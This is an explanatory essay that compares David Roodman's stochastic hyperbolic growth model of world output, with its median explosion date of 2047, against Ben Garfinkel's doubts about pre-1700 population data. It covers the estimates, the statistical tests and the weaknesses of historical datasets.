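# Does Economic History Point to Explosive Growth? Roodman's Model and Garfinkel's Doubts

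## Hyperbolic growth and the figures behind the dispute

The world economy now doubles in size in about twenty years. In antiquity, a doubling appears to have taken many centuries. Economists and forecasters disagree about why growth sped up and whether that history is any guide to the present century. One view, continuous acceleration, holds that larger economies grow faster, so a single process has been raising the growth rate throughout history, though with a lot of noise. The fairly steady growth of recent decades may then be only a lull, and another acceleration, with artificial intelligence as the usual suggested cause, would fit the past pattern. The rival view holds that the Industrial Revolution was a phase transition that changed how growth works and moved the economy from a slow regime to a fast one. If so, the earlier millennia give much less reason to expect another surge.

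David Roodman fitted an equation of accelerating growth to 12,000 years of world output in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Three months later, Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures for earlier periods are too poor to show any such trend.

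Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Its doubling time is about 20 years at 3.5% annual growth, 70 years at 1%, and nearly 700 at 0.1%. GWP measures total output, not output per person, so it can grow because the population grows even if people stay as poor as before, which is roughly what happened for most of history.

### The growth equation

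Most of the argument turns on one short equation, with Y standing for GWP:

growth rate = s × Y^B

The constant s sets the general pace of growth, and the scale exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is 0, the economy grows exponentially at the constant rate s, like a bank balance at fixed interest. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate. If B is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises less than proportionally with size. At B = 0.55, for example, doubling the economy multiplies its growth rate by about 1.46. Growth with any B above 0 is called hyperbolic, and growth with B = 1 is called strict hyperbolic growth.

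Suppose an economy's first doubling takes 20 years. Because the economy is then twice as large, its growth rate at each stage of the second doubling is 2^B times what it was at the same stage of the first, so the second doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long. Each later doubling also takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before it.

- With B = 0 the factor is 1. Each doubling takes 20 years, and ten of them take 200.
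- With B = 1 the factor is one half. The doublings take 20 years, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and however many terms one adds, the total never passes 40 years.
- With B = 0.55 the factor is about 0.683. The doublings take 20 years, 13.7, 9.3, 6.4 and so on, and the total approaches 20 ÷ (1 − 0.683), or about 63 years.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time, which ends at a date called the singularity. Any B above 0 produces a singularity, and with B at only 0.1 it arrives after about 300 years. In Roodman's general solution, output is proportional to the number of years left before the singularity, raised to the power −1/B. For B = 1, that is one divided by the years left, and growth of this kind is called hyperbolic because the graph is a hyperbola.

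The singularity is a property of the equation, not a prediction that output will be infinite, and the years just before it matter more for forecasting. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, defined "explosive growth" as growth above 30% a year. In the example with B = 0.55, growth passes 30% about seven years before the singularity, when the economy is about 55 times its starting size. With B = 1, it does so about four years before, when the economy is ten times its starting size.

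One value of B, 0.55, is Roodman's estimate for GWP. The other represents the strict claim that Garfinkel tests, that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy.

### From a doomsday date to a theory

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, published the equation in *Science* as a claim about population rather than economic output. They started from the observation that exponential growth requires no contact between individuals. Two villages that each grow by 1% a year also grow by 1% combined. But people compete for food, which slows growth, and copy one another's inventions, which speeds it up. If the second effect is stronger, the growth rate should rise with population.

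The three fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The curve fitted closely, with a B of almost exactly 1, and reached infinity late in 2026. They announced a "doomsday" for Friday 13 November that year.

The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out in a Newsweek interview that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, goes further and argues that von Foerster never believed in the date at all and expected social, biological or ecological limits to curb population growth.

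In 1960 world population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the hyperbolic formula it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Actual population followed the curve only until the 1990s. The formula gives more than 20 billion people for 2019, when there were 7.6 billion. According to Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a plain-language companion to his technical paper, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Women were having fewer children, down from about five each in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s.

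Extrapolation is risky because a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still fail within four decades of publication. The failure of a population curve doesn't settle the question about output, which depends on how much people produce as well as how many of them there are. Roodman notes that growth in total economic activity has slowed much less than population growth. Another reason he prefers GWP is that he thinks it better measures a society's capacity to innovate.

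The engineers had a curve and a loose story about cooperation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic mechanism by joining an assumption about ideas to an assumption about food. A new technique costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and technology will improve at a rate proportional to population:

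growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is research productivity per person. The assumption about food comes from Malthus. Land is fixed, so extra people lower output per head. Population rises when income is above subsistence and falls when it is below, so better technology ends up supporting more people at the same income instead of making anyone richer. How many more depends on land's share of output. If that share is one third, which Kremer considers generous, each 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people. Population then grows three times as fast as technology. Because technology's growth rate is proportional to population, population's growth rate is too, which makes the growth strictly hyperbolic.

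B equals exactly 1 only if each percentage point of technical progress is no harder to find than the last. Kremer relaxes this assumption with an equation from the economist Charles Jones. If each invention adds a fixed amount to the stock of technology rather than a fixed percentage, B is about two thirds. Growth still accelerates, even though a given percentage improvement takes more and more research.

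Using population figures from one million BCE to 1980, Kremer estimated B at 1.03, with a standard error of 0.08. The estimate depends on how the data are treated. It rises to 1.22 if the series stops in 1960, before population growth slowed. Without a correction for the very uneven gaps between observations, it is 1.43 for the series ending in 1980 and 0.91 for the one ending in 1960. Kremer himself advises caution. "About 1" is a fair summary, but the estimates vary more than any one of their standard errors suggests.

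He also compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500 and found that those with more land, and hence more people at the start, had faster technological change. This comparison does not need a long series of world totals.

In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to catch up with technology, so income rises slowly. Once people are rich enough, they choose to have fewer children, and population growth slows on its own. This would explain why the predicted doomsday never came, although Kremer was writing 25 years after population growth peaked and was explaining a slowdown that had already begun.

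### Building the series

Roodman calculates output at each date by multiplying population by income per person. For dates before 10,000 BCE, he uses three population figures that Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. For 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE, he uses the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. He uses figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison for 1500 to 2010, and from the United Nations after that.

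Income is harder to estimate. Maddison's estimates for the world begin in the year 1, followed by 1000, 1500 and later dates. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes $400 per person per year in 1990 dollars, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. He fills the gaps between these dates before 1500 by assuming that the logarithm of income moved in step with the logarithm of population. By 1200, for example, population had completed about 61% of its logarithmic rise between 1000 and 1500. Income was $453 in 1000 and $625 in 1500 (Roodman includes later revisions for western Europe), and 61% of the way between those figures, again in logarithms, is $551. Multiplying this by 360 million people gives a GWP of $198 billion.

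Roodman acknowledges that the rule sometimes gives wrong results. Historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death, when fewer people shared the same land, but in his series world income per head falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

The table gives some of Roodman's figures. The last column is the average doubling time of GWP since the row above, calculated from them.

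| Year | Population (millions) | Income per head (1990 $) | GWP (billions of 1990 $) | Average doubling time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | 1,780 |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 830 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 220 |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 46 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 18 |

Taken at face value, the last column supports the case for acceleration. But between 10,000 BCE and 1500, population rises about 110-fold, while income per head rises by little more than half. The dispute about economic growth in that period is therefore mostly about population estimates, which have fewer independent sources than they appear to. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that Kremer, Maddison and the widely used historical database HYDE all take figures from McEvedy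 and Jones, who relied on estimates from decades earlier. Kremer reran his test on three other population series and again found faster growth at higher population, but this is weaker confirmation if the compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

Kremer also worried that compilers had filled gaps in the data to fit their theories of history. He thought any such bias in McEvedy and Jones's estimates would work against his own theory, since they believed population jumped after a great invention and then levelled off. Garfinkel's doubts about the record before 1700 are much more fundamental.

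The main alternative income figures come from the economist Brad De Long. In 1998 he observed that income per head and population growth had risen together from the early nineteenth century until about the Second World War, and he projected that relationship back to one million BCE. Roodman rejects this method because the relationship comes from an era when the world was leaving Malthusian conditions, and may not hold for the era before that.

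### Who wrote when, and who read whose draft

Roodman's technical paper and its companion post are both dated 15 June 2020. He did not put the paper on the preprint server arXiv until May 2026, so readers who find it there could easily mistake it for a new result, but its data end in 2019. Garfinkel's post appeared in September 2020, and Davidson's report on explosive growth followed in 2021.

Garfinkel published after Roodman but was not replying to him. He had written nearly all of his document before Roodman's came out, and he examines Kremer's version of the hypothesis. The two had read each other's drafts, though. Roodman thanks Garfinkel for comments, along with Jones, Davidson and two other colleagues at Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky and Carl Shulman. Garfinkel thanks Roodman, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the philosopher Will MacAskill, the blogger Scott Alexander, Matt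 van der Merwe and, above all, Asya Bergal. Christiano then replied to Garfinkel at length in the comments under the post.

Roodman and Garfinkel also tested accelerating growth against different alternatives. As Garfinkel points out, Roodman mostly compares it with growth at one constant rate throughout history. Garfinkel compares it with a step up in the growth rate in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, which is much harder to rule out.

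## Roodman's model and its median date of 2047

Before fitting a model to data, Roodman asks what pattern of growth economic theory would predict over ten thousand years. He concludes that the theory readily produces accelerating growth but produces steady growth only if economists build it in by assumption.

### Why steady growth is the special case

The standard model of growth goes back to the economists Robert Solow and Trevor Swan in the 1950s. Labour, capital and technology produce output. People consume most of it and invest the rest in new capital. Labour and technology grow at rates that the economist sets from outside the model. Extra machines add less and less if the number of workers and the state of knowledge stay the same, so investment in capital can't sustain growth alone. In the long run, income per head grows only as fast as technology does, so an economist who assumes that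 technology improves by 1% a year will find income per head settling at 1% growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined projections of GWP to 2100 and found that most of them set the growth of technology from outside in this way, typically at a constant rate.

Roodman lets output flow back into technology and labour as well as capital, since richer societies spend more on research and can support more people. His plain-language post illustrates the effect with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, as if someone had built a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, because everyone can use the same idea at once. Output is now 4, so the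 next generation has four times as much to reinvest. Each input triples from 2 to 6, which raises output to 36. One more round takes each input from 6 to 42 and output to 1,764. Output therefore grows 4-fold in the first generation, 9-fold in the second and 49-fold in the third.

Depreciation complicates this, because machines wear out, people die and societies lose skills. If the economy is too small to replace what it loses, it shrinks. Roodman proves that when every input depends on output, constant positive growth requires the model's coefficients to satisfy an exact equality, which he considers unrealistic. Otherwise growth rates typically either rise toward infinity or fall until the economy is shrinking at the rate its inputs depreciate. He simulated two Stone Age economies that each started with 1 unit of population, but one had 0.03117 units of every other input and the other had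 0.03107. The first barely changes for a long time and then explodes around 1800, a date he arranged by his choice of starting value, while the second never escapes poverty.

Growth can keep accelerating even if research gets steadily harder. Adapting American figures for 1930 to 2015 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, Roodman estimates that each time technology doubles, a dollar of research adds only about an eighth as much technology as before. In his simulated economy, the explosive tendency would disappear only if that yield fell to 1/512 of its previous level with each doubling.

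Davidson accepts this theory for most of history but thinks steady growth also has a good explanation. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer produced more labour. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns. Growth then became steady because the rising number of researchers offset the rising difficulty of research. Roodman calls an earlier version of this idea, from Charles Jones, sensible, but points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at nearly the same rate. This only partly answers Davidson's explanation, which depends on the number of researchers, and that number kept growing exponentially. Roodman is right that steady growth needs an explanation, but he is too quick to suggest that economists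 lack one.

The theory also justifies fitting a single equation to GWP. Roodman shows that as a system of many inputs nears explosion, their growth accelerates together, and output comes to follow the one-variable equation with a single exponent B. But a one-variable model can't represent the Malthusian balance between population and income.

### Adding random shocks

Roodman's equation is a diffusion model, which means that small random shocks arrive at every moment and feed into later growth. Over a very short interval dt, output Y changes by

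dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) × dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) × dW

- The term s × Y^(1+B) is reinvestment. Divided by Y, it becomes s × Y^B, the growth rate in the simple hyperbolic equation.
- The term δ × Y is depreciation when δ is negative. Roodman's preferred estimate is a loss of only about 0.003% a year. So low a rate would be absurd for buildings or people, but he thinks it can make sense if the stock that matters in the long run is ideas.
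- The last term contains the shocks. dW is a random nudge, up or down, independent of everything before it, and σ sets its strength.

A shock changes the size of the economy, and therefore how fast it grows afterwards. An invention that comes a thousand years early can bring forward everything that follows.

Roodman chose the square root in the last term for mathematical convenience. It allows him to replace Y with X = Y^(−B), which falls to zero as output goes to infinity, so output explodes when X reaches zero. The mathematician William Feller solved the equation for X in 1951, and financial economists later adopted it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. With Feller's solution, Roodman can write down the probability of any level of output at any date without simulating it.

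The drawback is that B sets both how growth accelerates and how shocks scale with the economy. Roodman warns that this may misstate how random history has been, and his fitted values suggest that it does. At 2019 output, they imply yearly shocks to growth with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, a figure he does not report. But in his series, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −1% and a little over 7%.

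The diffusion model fixes a flaw in Kremer's regression. Kremer predicted population growth between one observation and the next from the population at the start, and added one random error for each interval. Suppose this is right for five-year intervals. A lucky first five years leaves a larger population, which then grows faster in the next five, so the error over ten years combines two shocks and the extra growth caused by the first. Kremer's method instead gives a ten-year interval one simple error, which contradicts the five-year model and tends to make extreme outcomes look rarer than they would be.

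To compare the precision of his method with that of Kremer's, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories from his fitted equation, with B set at 0.552. He sampled each at 36 dates, spaced like the real ones, and then estimated B by both methods. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, and Kremer's had one of 0.136. Kremer's method would need about seven times as much data to be equally precise. But Roodman acknowledges that his method was bound to do better, because the artificial histories came from his own equation. The test shows how much precision his method adds if that equation is right.

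### The estimates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his GWP series. Two go back to one million BCE and two to 10,000 BCE. Within each pair, one uses every year after 1950 and the other uses only every tenth year, plus 2019.

| Series begins | Data after 1950 | B | Standard error of B | Median explosion year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
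| 1,000,000 BCE | Every tenth year | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every tenth year | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids the period before language, when ideas may have spread no faster than the descendants of the people who had them. Using one year in ten reduces the influence of booms and recessions. Output tends to fall back after a boom, and in annual data this could look like evidence that larger economies grow more slowly. These reasons are fair, but going from one year in ten to every year moves the median by 26 years, even though both series describe the same history.

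When the model is fitted to the longest series with annual data and started in one million BCE, it gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Perhaps our ancestors were very lucky, and only the descendants of a species that lucky could exist to fit growth models. Roodman also allows that the model may be substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

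In the preferred fit, the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10^−69, with a standard error nearly fifty times as large. More importantly, the calculation assumes the equation always holds, so it leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. Roodman's 95% range of plus or minus 16 years around 2047 describes uncertainty about the median. Even if the fitted values were exactly right, shocks would spread the explosion dates, with 90% of them falling between about 2039 and 2059 under his formula.

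The estimate of B also bears on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Under some simplifying assumptions about the other inputs, a B of 0.55 implies that a given amount of research spending has added roughly the same amount to technology throughout history. Research may have become less productive in recent decades, but Roodman sees no clear trend over the longer period.

When Roodman fits the model to world population instead of output, B is almost the same, at 0.56, which is about half of Kremer's estimate. But the median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Roodman attributes the later date to the worldwide fall in fertility. The model fits income per head much worse. Starting from the level in 10,000 BCE, its median explosion date for world income per head is about 6800 BCE. The model fits GWP and population best, and these moved together for most of history.

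### Where the fit fails

Roodman ran 10,000 simulated histories forward from 10,000 BCE, and actual output lies mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the parameters to match this same path, and a successful fit should put it roughly near the middle. There is also only one real past to compare, and its observations are not separate successes, since a path near the middle in 1000 BCE will probably still be near it in 500 BCE. Finally, the simulated range is so wide that many quite different pasts would have fitted inside it. In a batch of twenty histories, one explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not done so by 5000 CE.

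A more demanding test measures where each observation falls, as a percentile, in the range predicted from the one before. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a high one should not make the next more likely to be high. Roodman finds that the preferred fit passes the test for evenness, though perhaps only because 35 observations are too few to reveal a failure. It fails the test for independence (p = 0.007) because the errors run in streaks. The fits to annual data fail both tests.

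One streak of high results covers the Industrial Revolution. Roodman refitted the model using only the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He next added the 1820 figure to predict 1870, then the 1870 figure to predict 1913. Both times output again landed above the 90th percentile, even though the model now included the earlier surge. If the model were right, three given observations would all land above the 90th percentile about once in a thousand tries. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably broke with the past, which is also what one would expect after a phase transition.

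The other streak runs the opposite way and is continuing. In the preferred fit, the percentiles fall steadily from 1960 because growth has not accelerated as predicted. Roodman does not calculate the size of the gap, but it can be estimated. On a smooth hyperbolic curve, the number of years left before the singularity is 1 ÷ (B × growth rate). With B = 0.55 and 28 years left until 2047, growth in 2019 should have been 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. In his series it was 2.9% that year and averaged 3.6% from 2010 to 2019. At 3.6%, the same formula gives a singularity around 2070.

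The gap arises because the equation predicts growth from the size of the economy alone and ignores how fast the economy has grown recently. With Roodman's fitted values, it gives average growth of about 2% for 1960, 4% for 1990 and 7% for 2019 (slightly above the 6.5% from the smooth curve, because of the shocks). Actual growth was 5% a year in the 1960s and 3.1% in the 1990s. The median date of 2047 therefore depends on growth soon returning to the long-run curve, which would require the growth rate to nearly double. Each decade in which this doesn't happen makes the date later. When Roodman stopped the preferred series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, so nineteen more years of data moved it sixteen years later. With De Long's income figures and the same cut-off, the median was 2022.

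Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that it is hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a century-long pause. That is a reasonable defence of acceleration in general, but it adds little support for the 2047 date. The evidence that B is above zero is much stronger than the evidence for the date. In all four samples the estimate is at least ten standard errors above zero, and Roodman's tests firmly reject growth at one constant rate throughout history. However, the standard errors are probably too small, because they assume independent shocks and the streaks suggest otherwise.

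### What Roodman makes of infinity

Roodman follows the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat a singularity as a sign that a model no longer applies and that some neglected factor has begun to matter. One such factor is the time people take to adopt innovations, which the equation assumes spread around the world instantly. A simulation that moves in finite steps produces enormous numbers but never infinity. A very large economic expansion would still be possible, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause.

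Natural resources could change the outcome more drastically. In the simulated economy that explodes around 1800, Roodman had held resources fixed. He then let them renew themselves by 0.1% a year while production used them up. At first resources slowly build up, and the take-off comes about a thousand years earlier. But the growing economy then consumes them faster than they recover, and output falls to zero. The simulation shows that a model can reproduce the acceleration of the past without predicting infinite output. It doesn't show that collapse is likely, because the numbers are illustrative and nobody in the simulation responds to the shortage by conserving resources or finding substitutes. Roodman argues that the infinities in simpler versions are therefore no reason to reject accelerating-growth models as a class.

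Roodman takes the infinities as a sign of instability. If growth feeds on itself, the economy may surge or crash, and it has no natural tendency to settle at a steady 2% or 3%. This conclusion is much less specific than a median date of 2047 and depends less on the details of the fit. It still requires output to feed back into all the inputs, and Davidson believes the fall in fertility broke that link.

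Roodman presents his model as an outside view, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's term for a forecast based on how often similar things have happened before. An inside view starts from present circumstances, and on that view world growth should drift down to 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman wants forecasters to weigh both views and does not claim that his should win. *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?*, a forum post about transformative AI (TAI), ranks the model below forecasts that use more relevant information about AI, but recommends it as an answer to people who dismiss TAI as out of line with historical trends.

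## Garfinkel's doubts about the record before 1700

Both sides accept that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel asks whether it had already been speeding up for thousands of years, as continuous acceleration requires. He finds "approximately nothing to suggest" that it had. Most of the early figures are unreliable, and most don't clearly show acceleration even if taken at face value. A one-off change around the Industrial Revolution therefore fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration does. Garfinkel does not claim that growth was steady before then. He concludes that nobody knows much about early growth rates, and that history gives less reason to expect another surge than people might suppose.

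### Where the early figures come from

Kremer (1993) took most of his population figures after 10,000 BCE from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Garfinkel traced the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman uses the same atlas for population up to 1400, so the doubt applies to his series too.

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, finds that the atlas's figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones were frank about their methods: "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." For Burma, they cite only a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses that began in 1871, yet their figures go back to 400 BCE. They gave 35% of countries the same growth between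 the years 1 and 1000. Errors from a guess repeated across many countries would not cancel out in a world total the way independent errors partly would.

In other places, McEvedy and Jones seem to have decided what kind of economy a country had and then estimated how many people it could support. This is a problem for Roodman because part of his output series then rests on their opinions about output.

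Some of the evidence is better. Roodman points out in his Open Philanthropy post that ancient China and Rome held censuses. He also notes that published world population totals rarely differ by more than 30%. But according to Guinnane, McEvedy and Jones themselves indicate that their totals agree with earlier ones largely because of how they constructed them.

### The figure for 1 CE

The population estimate for 1 CE matters a great deal because it separates the first 10,000 years of the series from the 1,500 that followed. McEvedy and Jones put it 100 million below the figure for 1000 CE. They defended this partly by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they believed population had followed. Caldwell and Schindlmayr, whom Guinnane cites, call this reasoning dangerously circular. If McEvedy and Jones chose the estimate to fit a curve, it can't be used as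 evidence of the curve's shape.

A fairly small error in the figure for 1 CE could account for the faster population growth that Roodman's series shows after that date. Constant growth of about 0.041% a year would also take the population from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 438 million in 1500. At that rate, the population in 1 CE would have been 237 million, about 40% above the figure in the series. The compilers of HYDE put the margin of error for that date at 75% either way.

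Christiano leans towards continuous acceleration, but in his comments on Garfinkel's post he provisionally concedes this point. He thinks the figure for 1 CE could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, which would make it useless for judging whether growth sped up. His overall view doesn't change much, because discarding the figure removes evidence against acceleration as well as for it. Growth between 1 and 1500 was slower than a model of acceleration would predict.

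He also argues that growth could not have been steady if the usual figures are anywhere near right. If the economy grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE, and had grown at the same average rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000, over those earlier years. In Roodman's series, output grows only 49-fold over the same period. Given Roodman's figure for 1 CE, a 13,000-fold rise would put world output in 10,000 BCE at about $6 million, enough to keep 15,000 people at subsistence. Roodman puts the population at that date at 4 million, and even a very bad guess is unlikely to be wrong by that much.

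However, the calculation raises growth after 1 CE to nearly the sixth power, which magnifies any error. Christiano points out that if growth between 1 and 1500 was only twofold, the same rate implies roughly a 100-fold rise over the previous 10,000 years, which is much more plausible. The argument is good evidence that the standard figures imply acceleration, but weak evidence that acceleration happened, because it depends on the figure Christiano has already agreed to distrust.

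Garfinkel raises a separate doubt about the years after 1500, when American crops such as potatoes and maize reached Europe and Asia and probably helped populations surge. This doubt matters less here because Roodman's series already shows 3.5-fold growth between 1 and 1500, and that rate alone would imply about 4,200-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years.

### Roodman's test for data errors

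To allow for bad data, Roodman gives the oldest observations a third as much weight as modern ones and tests whether errors in them could have distorted his results. The test uses HYDE's margin of error at each date, h, which is 1 for 10,000 BCE, 0.75 for 1 CE, 0.25 for 1700 and 0.01 from 2000 on. He first multiplies every GWP figure by e^(−h), which cuts the figure for 10,000 BCE by 63% and the one for 1 CE by 53% but barely changes the modern ones. This lowers B from 0.55 to 0.49 and moves the median explosion year from 2047 to 2050. He then multiplies by e^h instead, which more than doubles both ancient figures, raises B to 0.62 and moves the median to 2043.

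Errors of this kind hardly affect the forecast. But Roodman moves all the figures in the same direction, by amounts that change smoothly from one date to the next. A separate error at one date could change the pattern of early growth much more. The table compares his two adjustments with a case that changes only the 1 CE figure, by the same factor as in his upward adjustment. The doubling times are calculated from his GWP figures and HYDE's margins.

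| GWP figures | Average doubling time, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE (years) | Average doubling time, 1 to 1500 CE (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roodman's series | 1,780 | 830 |
| All dates adjusted downward | 1,670 | 610 |
| All dates adjusted upward | 1,900 | 1,280 |
| Only 1 CE adjusted upward | 1,490 | 2,070 |

Growth speeds up after 1 CE in Roodman's series and in both of his adjusted versions, but it slows down if only the figure for 1 CE changes. His test therefore leaves out the error that Garfinkel and Christiano consider most damaging.

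The estimate of B also comes from the whole series, including the undisputed rapid growth since 1700, so it could remain stable even if the early figures were badly wrong. Roodman has good grounds for saying that this kind of error in the ancient data would not change his forecast much, but that doesn't answer Garfinkel's question about growth before 1700.

### Fitting only the earlier centuries

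Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding one date at a time. For the data up to 1700, his confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. B becomes significantly greater than 0 only around 1750. Earlier growth wasn't necessarily steady, though, because the interval includes values such as 0.4, at which a hundredfold increase in population would raise the growth rate more than sixfold.

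The dates are unevenly spaced, so some growth rates are averages over thousands of years and others over a century or less. When Garfinkel weights each rate by the length of its interval, B is significantly above 0 for most of the period, although still below 1. But this result comes mostly from one data point, the growth rate between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. That interval covers more than 40% of the time up to 1700, so it gets more than 40% of the weight. Without it, B again isn't significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

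Garfinkel notes that this interval roughly covers the first transition to farming. People who think growth accelerated continuously have no reason to exclude it, since they expect slow growth when the population is small. Still, it is hard to be confident about a trend over nearly 12,000 years if it depends on one growth rate calculated from two guesses.

Garfinkel gives his own regressions little weight and describes many of the data points as close to "armchair guesses". Guinnane's work adds another reason for caution, which is that McEvedy and Jones apparently believed population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. If they built that belief into their figures, a regression that finds B close to 0 may partly reflect their assumption. Poor data weaken the evidence against early acceleration as well as the evidence for it.

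Using the whole of history would provide better data, but it wouldn't separate the two views. Garfinkel imagines a population that doesn't grow at all before 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. Before 1700, every observation pairs the same small population with zero growth. By 1770 the population is four times as large, and by 1840 sixteen times, but it is still growing by 2% a year. Size has no effect on growth within either period. With B at 0, the equation allows only one growth rate for all of history, which will be too high before 1700 or too low afterwards. A positive B fits better because it gives small populations low growth and large populations high growth. The regression therefore produces a significantly positive B even though growth changed only once.

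Roodman replies that Garfinkel looks at the fitted curve and ignores the errors around it. Any curve can fit any data if the errors can take any form, so a proper test requires specifying how they should behave, for instance that each is independent of the last. In Garfinkel's example, a hyperbolic curve would predict too little growth just after 1700 and too much later on, and a check for independence could detect this pattern. Kremer did check his errors. Garfinkel answers that he was criticising only Kremer's regressions, not those checks, and accepts that he never said what would count as confirmation. He then suggests as a standard that, with accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible model of the shocks, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5.

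Roodman is right about the principle, but it also counts against his model. His preferred fit errs in streaks, predicting too little growth at first and too much later, and a single step up in growth would leave much the same pattern. Such tests can reveal little about earlier dates, because the compilers smoothed and rounded the figures. Roodman concedes that with data this bad, sophisticated mathematics may give no more insight than verbal argument.

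His other objection is that Garfinkel mostly tests strict hyperbolic growth, with B = 1. Growth accelerates with any B above 0, so evidence against B = 1 counts against Kremer's estimate but not Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel calls this "a completely valid criticism". He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised his document. For the population figures, he mostly tested whether B was above 0. For the archaeological evidence, he kept to B = 1 because growth at that value differs enough from steady growth to allow at least a weak judgement from rough graphs.

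### Evidence from archaeology and genetics

Garfinkel also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the atlas. He first thought genetic studies might help, because they estimate how "effective population size" changed over time. This measure is related to genetic diversity, and for humans it is vastly smaller than the number of people alive. A commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out that it can fall while the real population is rising. If a tribe with better farming wipes out another and takes its land, there may soon be more people but less genetic diversity. Studies of ancient DNA suggest that such replacements were common. Garfinkel agreed that researchers probably can't infer trends in total population from these data.

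Garfinkel trusts radiocarbon dates more. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bones and other material that archaeologists can date, so the number of dated remains from each period gives a rough idea of how population changed. Each date has a margin of error, so researchers spread it over a range of years and add up the probabilities. They also correct for the loss of older material. The result shows relative changes in population, not the number of people.

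Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. Most of the graphs show sudden growth, which the archaeologists often attribute to the start of intensive farming in that region. In many cases the population then levels off or falls. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) gives an example from the central Mediterranean, based on 5,263 dates. Activity there began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for a thousand years. *Estimating the prevalance of post-agricultural population declines through the global radiocarbon record* (Roe and Hinz, 2024) notes that researchers have inferred such booms and busts in several parts of the world but do not yet know whether farming itself tends to cause them.

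Garfinkel finds that average growth over the few thousand years around a growth spurt was typically close to the standard estimates for 1 to 1500 CE. If that is right, growth in those later centuries may not have been unusual. But a region in the middle of a farming boom is not a fair sample of the world, since other regions may have been growing much more slowly.

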